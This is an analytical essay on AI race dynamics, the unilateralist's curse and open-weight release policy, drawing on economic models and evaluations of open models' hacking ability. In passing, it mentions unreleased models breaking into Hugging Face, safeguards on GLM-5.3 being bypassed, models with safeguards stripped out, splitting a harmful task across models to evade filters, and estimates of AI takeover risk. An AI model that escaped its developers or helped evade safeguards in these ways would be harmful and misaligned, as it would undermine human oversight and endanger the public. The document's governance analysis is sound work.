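*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research or society's preparedness, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. The risk of disaster depends only on how far the more advanced firm is above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate *α* and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate *β*.

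Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies, racing and pacing. Firms that race go at full speed forever. Firms that pace advance in step with the safety threshold when they are level with each other. If one is ahead, the other goes at full speed to catch up, and the leader waits when waiting is worthwhile. Which of these strategies is an equilibrium depends on the effective hazard, *λ*, which is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as valuable as it is under the actual, changing risk. The last column uses *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = ½, from one of their examples.

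| Effective hazard | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? | Range in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Yes | No | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two cutoffs | Yes | Yes | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | No | Yes | Above 1 |

The cutoffs follow from what a firm gives up by slowing down. When both firms slow from full speed to *g*, each loses profit growth of (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), because the rival's slower progress offsets part of the loss. A firm that slows down alone loses (1 − *g*)*α*, since its rival advances anyway. Between the cutoffs, the danger is great enough that both firms prefer to slow down together, but too small for either to slow down if its rival won't. In the example, with a hazard of 0.9, a leader that slows down despite such a rival and then resumes racing gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races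 from the start.

That middle range is an assurance game. Below it, only racing can last, but the firms are not in a prisoner's dilemma, because they earn more by racing than by pacing. Other people bear the danger, and their losses don't reduce the firms' profits. Faster safety progress, higher risk and more patient firms all favour pacing. If safety starts far enough behind, the leader races forever, even in an equilibrium where it would have paced from a better starting point.

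There is no prisoner's dilemma in these three ranges because each firm sees what the other is doing and can respond at once. If the firms had to choose once and for all without seeing each other, they could easily be in one. With a constant hazard of 0.9, the example's other values and a discount rate of 3, the model's formulas give these payoffs per unit of initial profit:

| First firm's payoff | Rival paces | Rival races |
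|---|---|---|
| **First firm paces** | 0.400 | 0.256 |
| **First firm races** | 0.417 | 0.345 |

Each firm does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both prefer the 0.400 they get when neither races to the 0.345 they get when both do. When the firms can see each other, a firm has no reason to start racing, because its rival would immediately race too and it would get 0.345.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider an intermediate case, in which a firm's new capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them, after a fixed lag. A firm can then race in secret and build a lead before its rival reacts. Pacing remains unsustainable at low hazards, and at high hazards it is sustainable however long the lag. At hazards in between, it is sustainable only if the lag is short enough. With the values above, the longest lag at which pacing is sustainable is about 0.61 units of time at a hazard of 0.9,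 but only 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6. Firms therefore have to watch each other more closely when the race seems less dangerous to them. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs, such as the testing organisation METR, could shorten the lag.

If this carries over to release, a lab that keeps its best model internal may make its rivals less willing to slow their own development, because it also hides its progress from them. The lab could reduce this effect by letting outsiders evaluate the model and publish the results. In this version of their model, Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a capability creates no risk until the firm deploys it. The break-in at Hugging Face by unreleased models contradicts that assumption.

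### Hazards that add up across labs

The economist Gan (2026) assumes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that every lab, including those behind the leader, adds to the danger. He models what he calls the takeoff period, from the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, each lab decides what share of its computing power to use to make models more capable. Slower progress gives safety research more time, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them stand to gain.

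A lab will accept another month of delay only if it reduces the cumulative hazard by enough. (A reduction of 1% means that the hazard, added up over the whole period, falls by 0.01.) Gan works out how large the reduction has to be in three situations:

| Situation | Smallest reduction that justifies a month's delay | With Gan's numbers |
|---|---|---|
| One rule sets the same pace for all labs | *r* | 0.25% |
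| Labs choose separately, with no prize for speed | *N* × *r* | 0.75% |
| Labs choose separately and compete for a prize | *N* × *r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π* | 8.3% |

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate and *N* is the number of labs, three in Gan's main case. A lab acting for itself counts only the third of the hazard that it bears, so the reduction has to be three times as large before it will wait. The prize is commercial leadership, which makes up a share *π* of everything the labs have at stake, and *κ* measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning it. With his value for *κ*, being a year ahead of a rival multiplies a lab's odds against that rival by 2.5.

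Three racing labs get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under the common rule that is best for the labs jointly, the period lasts 69 months and the probability is 6%. If the rule can add no more than 12 months, the probability falls only to 47%. With more labs racing, the period is shorter and catastrophe is more likely. Two labs take about 28 months, with a 53% probability of catastrophe, and four take under 15 months, with an 81% probability.

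Taking away the prize but leaving the labs to choose separately lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%. Keeping the prize but making each lab bear the full hazard from its own research lowers it to 33%. Making both changes lowers it to 6%. The prize therefore accounts for more of the fall if it is removed first. Averaged over both orders, it explains about 65% of the fall. In a milder scenario, where racing carries a 25% probability of catastrophe, it explains 44%.

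These inputs are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose *κ* to match his assumption that racing labs spend half of their computing power on capability research. The model therefore shows how much a common rule would change if labs raced this fast and racing were this dangerous, but it can't be evidence that either is true. No value of *κ* reproduces the assumed race if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, or if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%. Gan also leaves out the revenue that labs earn from customers along the way, which is a large part of a release decision.

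Gan's most surprising result is that full openness can slow labs down without any agreement. Suppose every lab publishes all its capability findings immediately, so all labs work from the same frontier. No lab can get ahead, and speed no longer helps a lab win the prize. Each lab's research also moves every other lab forward, so it changes the shared hazard and everyone's arrival date in the same proportion. Each lab then weighs the whole hazard against the time saved, as someone setting a common rule for all labs would, and slows to the coordinated pace. By contrast, a lab that slows down on its own achieves much less, and Gan argues that a voluntary accord on safety audits leaves the incentive to race in place.

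Gan names three ways real publication falls short of this ideal. If findings come out late, the lab that made them has a head start until then. If labs keep some research private, they regain a reason to speed up. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which he leaves out of the model.

The result gives only limited support for open weights. Open weights give competitors a finished model, but not everything they need to build the next one. The catastrophe in Gan's model is also a loss of control during development, and he does not model harm by people who download what the labs publish. In the two-lab game, instant sharing removes the reward for going first, because *f* is zero and the first lab gets −3. But it does so only after the capability is out and the harm of 5 has begun. Labs that published everything would have less reason to hurry, but anyone who wanted to misuse a finding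 could start on the day a lab made it.

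## How disagreement about risk leads to early release

A harmful model can come out early even when no lab would gain customers by releasing it. Suppose several labs have the same capability, face the same gains and losses, and all want what is best for the world. Each still has to judge whether a release would do more good than harm, and their judgements will differ. If any lab can release alone, the most optimistic one determines whether the model comes out.

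Labs can draw different conclusions about risk from the same test results. In August 2025, before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested the model on practical knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and that open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. The best models came within five points of the estimated score of human experts. One lab could conclude that another open model would add little risk, while another could conclude that all of these models were too close to expert level to release openly. OpenAI released the weights, partly because gpt-oss was behind its closed models, as Ben Brooks writes in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the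 Frontier* (2025).

Labs also want different things from openness. Among the developers of the ten most downloaded open text models, Özcan and colleagues found one that seemed interested mainly in cost and performance, one working towards artificial general intelligence, and one whose stated mission was opening the most advanced models to everybody. Moonshot may have had a more practical motive. According to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, it stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Publishing the weights would let other companies host the model.

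Mistaken judgements and unusual preferences can both bring a release forward, but sharing evidence corrects only the mistakes.

### The unilateralist's curse

When several well-meaning actors can each do something alone, it will happen too often, because the most optimistic of them will do it even if the others decide against it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a livestock farmer who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have done the same. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

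The name comes from the winner's curse in auctions. When bidders estimate an item's value separately, the one with the highest estimate wins, so the winner has probably paid too much.

In the model, an action has a true value *V* that nobody knows. Each of *N* actors estimates *V* with a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is below *x*, a single actor holds back from a harmful action with probability *F*(−*V*). The probability that at least one of them acts is

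*P* = 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*

If a release has a true value of −1 and each lab's error follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a lab releases by mistake when its error is above 1, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that at least one lab makes this mistake is 29% with two labs, about 50% with four, 58% with five and 82% with ten. Adding an equally careful lab makes the harmful release more likely, even though no lab is reckless or selfish and each one's estimates are right on average.

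The chance that at least one of five labs releases the harmful model falls back to 16% if each lab requires an estimate of just over 0.82, instead of zero, before releasing. Each lab then releases the harmful model about 3% of the time. The stricter threshold has little effect on whether good models are released, because only one lab has to meet it. If the true value were +1, at least one of the five would still release the model about 99% of the time.

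Bostrom and colleagues also calculate the best threshold for acting when a group doesn't know beforehand whether an action is more likely to be good or bad. The threshold is 0.54 for two actors and about 1 for four. An actor can be equally cautious by recognizing that its decision to act matters only if everyone else has declined. It should therefore estimate the action's value on the assumption that nobody else thinks it worth doing. To do this, a lab needs to know how many rivals have the capability and have chosen to hold it back, but rivals that keep their best models internal hide that information.

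### When labs make the same mistakes

The figures above apply only if the labs' errors are independent. In practice the errors are probably correlated, since labs can use similar tests and read the same research. If all five labs made exactly the same error, the chance of a harmful release would be 16%, the same as for a single lab. With a correlation of 0.5 between any two labs' errors, the chance is about 41%.

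Correlation between the labs' errors reduces the curse, but it also makes sharing estimates less useful. Suppose the five labs average their estimates and release only if the average is positive. With independent errors, they release the harmful model about 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, they do so about 10% of the time.

A bias that every lab shares is worse, because averaging their estimates doesn't remove it. If every lab overrates the release by 1, their average estimate is as likely to be positive as negative, so even perfect cooperation leaves a 50% chance of releasing. Outside evaluators can help if they use different methods. In July 2026, while Moonshot was preparing to publish Kimi K3's weights, the British and American governments' AI testing bodies jointly examined the model's hacking ability and published their findings in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment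 of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Those findings give every lab better evidence about the model, though any flaw in the test could mislead all of them.

### Deliberation, deference and voting

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which actors in this situation should reduce their willingness to act alone by just enough to remove the group's bias. One way to follow it is for each actor to privately set a higher threshold for acting, and they consider several others.

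The simplest remedy is deliberation, in which the actors share data and reasoning before anyone acts. But some people still disagree after a full briefing, and sharing can be dangerous if the information itself is the concern. A lab that explained to its rivals exactly how its model could help build a weapon would spread some of that dangerous information.

Actors can also defer to someone else's decision while keeping their own opinion, which Bostrom and colleagues call "comply in action, defy in thought". Almost any rule for choosing who decides removes the bias, even one that picks the tallest person, although nobody then corrects that person's errors. Existing laws and customs are more plausible authorities. They may be enough within one country, but if actors defer to national law on an international question, the most permissive nation decides.

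A majority vote does better because one outlying estimate can't decide the outcome. Actors who can't communicate can still imagine how a vote would go and act accordingly. The table applies these rules to the five labs, assuming their errors are independent.

| Rule | Chance of release if the true value is −1 | Chance of release if the true value is +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Any lab may release | 58% | Almost 100% |
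| Any lab may release if its estimate is above 0.82 | 16% | 99% |
| One lab decides for all five | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| Labs average their estimates | 1% | 99% |
| Every lab must agree | Under 0.1% | 42% |

These odds depend on who votes. A vote among labs that have the capability leaves out any lab that decided not to build it because it seemed too dangerous, which tilts the result towards release. It also leaves out the public, who bear most of the consequences. Giving a vote to a lab that intends to release regardless of the result is hard to justify.

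### Free drivers

Voting can also help when nobody has made a mistake. *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman, 2015) studies actions so cheap that whoever wants the most of them can impose that amount on everyone. Weitzman called this a free-driver problem, in contrast to free riding. His example was cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Many countries could afford to do this alone, and one suffering badly from heat might want far more cooling than the rest of the world.

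If other labs can't reverse a release, the outcome is the highest level of openness that any lab prefers. For example, if five labs prefer levels of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 9 on a scale from 0 to 10, the world gets 9. The lab that wanted 9 may understand the risks well but care more about access, or less about misuse. In that case, showing it the other labs' evidence wouldn't change its decision.

Release fits this description fairly well, since publishing a finished model costs little and rivals can't undo it.

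Weitzman's solution is a vote that requires more support to raise the level of openness than to lower it. Suppose each unit of excess openness is three times as bad as each unit of missing openness. Raising the level should then require three quarters of the votes, and lowering it only one quarter. With the five labs above, a proposal to go from 1 to 2 passes with 80% support, but a proposal to go from 2 to 3 fails with 60%. The vote therefore settles at 2, where the total loss to the group is smallest, at 3.25 compared with 19.5 at level 9. Weitzman proves that the vote always selects the level with the smallest total loss in his model, where everyone weighs excess and shortfall in the same way. He proposed such a vote among countries, weighted by population, but admitted that the idea was almost surely naive because there is little precedent for international votes that bind the losers.

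Outsiders cannot easily tell a free driver from a lab that has misjudged a risk, because both release models that others would withhold. New evidence should change the mistaken lab's mind, but a free driver would still need an incentive or a rule to withhold the model.

### The case for open weights

The most permissive lab may still be right. If a release would do more good than harm, it is fortunate that one lab can go ahead without the others' agreement.

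A year after the curse paper, Bostrom was fairly favourable to openness in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). By openness he mostly meant publishing code and research. He expected the near-term effects to be mostly good, since software and ideas can spread at almost no cost. In the long run, he worried that openness would make the race to advanced AI so close that no developer could win while using a safety method that caused delay. But he thought openness might also stop a small group from monopolising the benefits. He thought openness about safety methods and goals was good in both the short and the long run.

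Ben Brooks's main concern is monopoly. He argues that if the best models are always closed, everyone else will have to rent essential technology from a few companies, a condition he calls "digital feudalism". He would allow powerful open models by default and restrict them only when there is confident evidence of an unacceptable risk that less drastic measures can't reduce. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA can also guard against misuse, so the model's own safeguards need not be the only protection. He accepts that open models are easier to misuse, and would let governments require outside evaluations before release.

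Waiting for strong evidence is a problem because it may arrive only after the weights are out. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends a cost-benefit analysis of each release instead of a standing commitment to openness, and calls it irresponsible to publish the weights of any model capable of creating weapons of mass destruction.

In July 2026 a large group of companies signed an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), that argued for openness on security grounds. They argued that defenders need models as good as the attackers', that outsiders can find and fix flaws in open models, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They conceded that nobody can take back released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. Many of the signatories sell chips or computing services, or build products on open models.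 Google and OpenAI, which make their money from closed models, also signed. Anthropic was the only frontier lab to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied three days after the letter's date that his company had never advocated a ban on open weights. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and agreed that they increase competition and give customers more control. He wanted mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and thought this would have to include China to work. He mainly disagreed that broad access favours defenders. He argued that in biology, an attacker with a capable model might make a pandemic virus quickly, while a defence would take years. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, Anthropic published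 a report two months later calling GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, a major cyberattack risk.

Whether access favours defenders depends partly on who would have got the capability anyway. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that a state agency or a rich criminal group can steal a closed model or find a substitute, while a small organisation defending itself may have to wait. In the baseline example, sophisticated attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and defenders take 1.43. After one year, about 61% of these attackers have one, compared with 50% of defenders, so an open release would have helped a larger share of defenders. But it would also give the capability to opportunists, who would otherwise have gone without it. Commey compares four release policies, from controlled access to unrestricted weights, and finds that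 each is best under some assumptions. A general claim that openness helps defenders or attackers is therefore of little use in judging a particular model.

Ryan Greenblatt estimates in the forum post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025) that releasing open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill around 100,000 people a year on average, mostly through a small added chance of a pandemic. He still thinks the benefits are probably larger, because outside researchers could use the weights to study AI safety and the public would become more aware of what AI can do. Both might reduce the risk, which he puts at roughly 30%, that far more powerful AI later takes control from humanity.

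Greenblatt's argument depends on how large he thinks the later risk is. He expects AI takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average, or about 1.6 billion people. Reducing that number by one part in 16,000 would save 100,000 lives. Nobody can measure an effect that small, and if a release raised the later risk by the same fraction, it would double the deaths expected from the release instead of cancelling them. One commenter doubted the benefit because they had found little sign that safety researchers used DeepSeek's largest open models. Greenblatt calls the benefit uncertain and doesn't campaign for such releases. He describes them as "unilateral and aggressive" unless an impartial and legitimate third party makes the decision.

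Greenblatt's view reverses once models can significantly speed up AI research, perhaps by making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast, or can copy themselves and survive without human help. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026) argues that current open models can't set off a cycle of AI building better AI, and that the urgent task is to stop development at the frontier. danielms works for a company that serves open models. Setting off such a cycle also requires more capability than Greenblatt's conditions do, so open models could meet his conditions well before they could start one.

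### Whether conformity gives the most cautious lab a veto

If labs shouldn't release what their peers would withhold, the most cautious lab may decide for everyone. In the table, when all five labs must agree, a release with a true value of +1 goes ahead only 42% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, since any one actor can block a good initiative by misjudging it. They cite vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example.

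The principle doesn't require unanimity, and a majority vote would approve the same release 97% of the time. But labs have no formal vote, and an informal norm against releasing anything a respected rival has called dangerous could give that rival something close to a veto, which it might use for commercial reasons.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, raises another objection, based on history. It lists people who did great good by defying those around them, including Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who campaigned for doctors to wash their hands. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might have done net harm in the past. They suggest that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, and that the curse offset excessive deference in earlier societies. The post's author replies that pressure to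 conform is still strong, and that people already understand the harms where caution is needed. The second point is weak for AI, because labs disagree about those harms.

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Armstrong offers a better way to decide when the curse matters. He argues that extra caution is needed where society has no later check for harm, and gives future AI as an example. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on despite possible side effects, because later trials exist to catch them. By this standard, conforming to other labs' judgment matters more when a lab releases open weights than when it hosts a model, which it can still correct or withdraw.

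Conformity can also help people cooperate against the public interest. An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, by Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), gives the example of a cartel of mafia bosses that any member could destroy by leaving. Society is better off if the bosses find it hard to cooperate. Labs that jointly withheld a model would be keeping a product off the market, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether they did it for safety or for profit. Giving people outside the industry a say in the decision would reduce the danger of collusion, but some of them would need to see the evidence, which may itself be hazardous.

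Labs that decide against a release can reconsider it later. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), a policy statement from an American lab that publishes open models, recommends releasing in stages and choosing at each step the most open option that the evidence supports. People who could have used the model still lose out while they wait. Each new review is also another chance to approve a harmful release by mistake. If the five labs voted ten times on the harmful release, with independent errors each time, their chance of approving it at least once would rise from 3% to about 27%.

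## Whether the most permissive lab sets global availability

Withholding a capability may achieve nothing if another lab has already released it. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at hacking, to trusted organisations that defend software. Two months later Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) agreed with the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain and three allies that it was too late to keep such abilities from malicious users. ORF Middle East, a think tank, also argues that restrictions on American models "relocated the frontier" without reducing attacks, because Chinese labs now lead in open weights.

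Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. The permissive lab's model has the capability that other labs are withholding.
2. The people who want the capability know about that model.
3. They can switch to it cheaply.
4. A second model would give them nothing extra.
5. The harm depends on the most accessible copy of the capability, and not on how many people use it.

If all five are true, the other labs' restraint changes nothing. Let *a*ᵢ be how easily the public can get the capability from lab *i*, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (a free download without safeguards). The harm then depends only on

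*A* = max(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ)

If the most permissive lab is at 0.9 and a cautious one moves from 0.2 to 0.8, global availability, *A*, is still 0.9. Availability follows the best-shot rule or, equivalently, protection follows the weakest-link rule. But if any of the premises is false, the cautious lab's decision can matter.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Open weights are the most permissive kind of release, so the first premise depends mainly on how far the best open models lag behind the best closed ones.

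The best open model lags closed models by about three months on general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag by taking an open model's score on an index that combines many tests and finding the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high. On 3 December the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

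A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Kimi K3 95 days, so the lag at release has gone up and down without a clear trend.

The lag looks longer in cybersecurity. Barry estimated it for the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), using an index of hacking and security tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores in *The Epoch Brief*. GLM-5.3, Z.ai's successor to GLM-5.2 and the best open model at the time, scored 160. That put it between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (157), released in March, and two models released in April, GPT-5.5 (162) and Mythos Preview (165). Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

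The two estimates use different counting rules, but this explains little of the gap between them. Epoch included Mythos Preview, which most people could not use, while Raschka counts only models on general release. Under Raschka's rule, the closed model that matched GLM-5.3 would be GPT-5.5, released 176 days before Epoch published its estimate. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 192 days before that estimate, so including it adds about two weeks.

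Timing matters more, because when Epoch published its estimate, the weights of GLM-5.3 had been out for over a month and those of Kimi K3.1 Pro had not yet been released. The closed models had also just pulled ahead in hacking ability. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, says the April models made some of the largest jumps it has seen. A lab can also be close to the frontier overall but trail in one skill, especially by choice, as Moonshot did when it removed material on cyberattacks from its training data.

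AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models lagged closed ones by four to seven months in the summer of 2026. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and found GLM-5.2 about as good as closed models released four months earlier. It also ran the models on simulated company networks, where an attack takes many steps. On one network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than tasks. Its internal tests had put the lag at six to ten months through most of 2025.

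More recently, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June, about five months before Moonshot published Kimi's weights. AISI concluded that the lag has stayed roughly the same while the hacking ability anyone can download has increased.

Estimates of how far open models lag can differ by months depending on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of roughly four to six months on tests with public data and eight to ten on tests with private data. One likely reason is that questions from public tests end up in training data, which raises a model's score without making it more capable. Tests also go out of date, so the research firm SemiAnalysis compares models from each period using benchmarks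 from that period. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about three months on general ability in October 2025 and about seven months on a test of furniture assembly from photographs in September 2026. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average general lag since January at four months.

The first premise is therefore false for the newest capabilities. On 3 December the best closed model on general release, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on Raschka's index, well above Kimi's 337. The lag behind unreleased models is probably longer, because Raschka notes that labs may have reached a given score privately before any public model did. But the premise becomes true for each capability in time, usually within a year.

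Because of this lag, the most permissive lab sets the availability date only if the leader waits longer than the lag before releasing. For dangerous skills, the date also depends on what counts as available. Anthropic's general release of Fable 5 in June gave the public a very capable model, but with filters on hacking questions. An outsider who wanted the hacking skills of Mythos 5 without Anthropic's approval had to wait for an open model to match them.

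The lab that is most permissive in general may still hold back a particular capability. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for safety testing because the model had become better at finding and exploiting software flaws. What a lab makes available therefore has to be checked separately for each capability. This is easier with open models, which anyone can download and test, than with a rival's closed model.

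### Leaks, theft and weak safeguards

A leak can make a model more widely available than the lab's policy allows. In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within about two weeks someone had posted them publicly online. The formula for the availability date leaves out labs that keep their models internal, but it has to include them if those models leak.

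The risk that a model's weights get out grows with the number of labs that hold them. Suppose, for illustration, that five labs hold the same dangerous model and each has a 2% chance a year of losing the weights. The chance that at least one loses them in a given year is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. Theft differs from a leak, because a government that steals a model has good reason to keep it to itself. The thief then has the capability, but the other labs' restraint still keeps it from everyone else.

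Weak safeguards have a similar effect. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques never worked against Anthropic's models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but other testers have also found weak safeguards in Z.ai's models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the safety nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its risky hacking and biology tasks.

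Two labs with the same written policy can therefore have very different positions on the scale from 0 to 1. If a hosted model's filters are easy to get around, the lab's real position is closer to that of a lab with no filters, although the hosting lab can still improve its filters later.

### Whether people know about the permissive model

The second, third and fourth premises resemble three conditions in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit in London. The brief examines a claim in some labs' safety policies that a lab can relax its safeguards without adding much risk once a competitor has released a similar model with weaker safeguards. For the risk of misuse to stay the same, bad actors must know about the competitor's model, be able to switch to it easily,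 and gain nothing from using both models. The brief rates the first two conditions as questionable and the third as unlikely to hold.

Someone planning harm may not be aware of the model that would help them most, and may use a famous model instead of a more capable one they have never heard of. If the lab behind the famous model relaxes its safeguards, that person gains help they would not otherwise have found, even though it was already public. An open model may also have a dangerous skill that nobody has yet reported or even noticed.

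A serious hacker is unlikely to stay unaware of a capable open model for long. About a week after Z.ai released GLM-5.2, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two security companies had found it on a par with leading American models in some cybersecurity tests. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking at its release, though still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Such reports help defenders prepare, but attackers can also use them to choose which model to download.

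Attackers can also find versions with the safeguards already removed. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, count thousands of such versions of advanced open models on Hugging Face. After OpenAI released gpt-oss, others published hundreds of altered versions of that model alone.

The second premise is weaker for people with no technical background, and perhaps for biology, where evaluators have more reason to withhold details of what a model can do.

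### What it costs to switch

Price rarely stops people who can program from using an open model. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot charges $2 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process) for text sent to Kimi K3.1 Pro and $10 per million for text it produces. This is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's closed models. Willison could also use Kimi through an interface compatible with OpenAI's, so a programmer with software built for OpenAI's models may only need to change the address, key and model name.

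AISI found a similar price difference between open and closed models of about the same hacking ability. At the developers' advertised prices, a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro did not get as far on that network, but on the short tasks that it and Claude Opus 4.5 both solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

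A company that hosts a model can monitor customers and close their accounts, whether or not it built the model. An attacker who wants to avoid this has to own or rent the hardware, which costs more. A model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro needs dozens of expensive chips. Smaller models need fewer but are less capable. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics processor matched the performance of frontier models within a year. For someone limited to such a machine, the relevant lag is the time until a small model catches up.

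That cost is falling. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology. A capability that only a well-funded group can run privately today may be affordable for an individual fairly soon, even if no lab changes its release policy.

Ease of use can matter as much as money. Someone who has only used a chat app may not know how to rent a server or load a model onto it. Williams and colleagues point out that moving from a closed model to an open one can be relatively costly, and that a bad actor may already be using the closed lab's product.

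Suppose 1,000 people would misuse a capability if they could. An open model has the capability, and so does a well-known lab's hosted model, which has effective filters. If 80% of these people know about the open model and three quarters of those can get it running, 600 people can use the capability. If the lab then drops its filters and all 1,000 can use its app, another 400 people gain the capability. The filters had been stopping them, even though they were all free to download the open model.

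Those 400 are probably the least skilled of the group, so they might account for much less than 40% of the harm. Excluding them matters more if the capability can make up for their lack of skill. A model that only speeds up an expert's work would add little to the harm they could do, but one that guides a beginner through every step could add a lot.

### What a second model adds

The fourth premise fails if two models have different strengths. Suppose an attack has two stages. One model succeeds at the first stage 90% of the time and at the second 40% of the time, and the other model's rates are reversed. An attacker who uses only one of the models succeeds 36% of the time (0.9 × 0.4), while an attacker who uses the better model for each stage succeeds 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). A lab that released the second model because it was no more dangerous than the first would have more than doubled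 the attacker's chances.

A weaker model can still add to what people can do with a stronger one built for the same purpose. Suppose one open model solves 86% of the tasks in a hacking test and another solves 81%. If their failures were independent, the two together would solve about 97%. In practice the figure would probably be lower, because tasks that one model fails are likely to be hard for the other. But it would stay at 86% only if the second model solved none of the tasks that the first one failed.

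A model can also contribute to harm with its safeguards intact. Jones and colleagues (2024, cited by Williams and colleagues) showed that someone can divide a harmful project between models that could not complete it alone. A capable model that refuses harmful requests does the difficult but innocent-looking parts, and a weaker model that does not refuse them does the easier but openly harmful parts. The capable model's filters may receive only ordinary questions.

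This result weakens the argument that the permissive lab decides everything, since a cautious lab's model can make the permissive lab's model more dangerous. The cautious lab could not prevent this kind of misuse with filters that check one request at a time. It would have to look for patterns across many requests or limit who can use the model, and either measure would also burden the many people who ask the same harmless questions for legitimate reasons.

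### Different harms follow different rules

The fifth premise, that only the most accessible copy matters, is roughly true for some harms and clearly false for others, so different aggregation rules can apply to the same release, depending on the harm.

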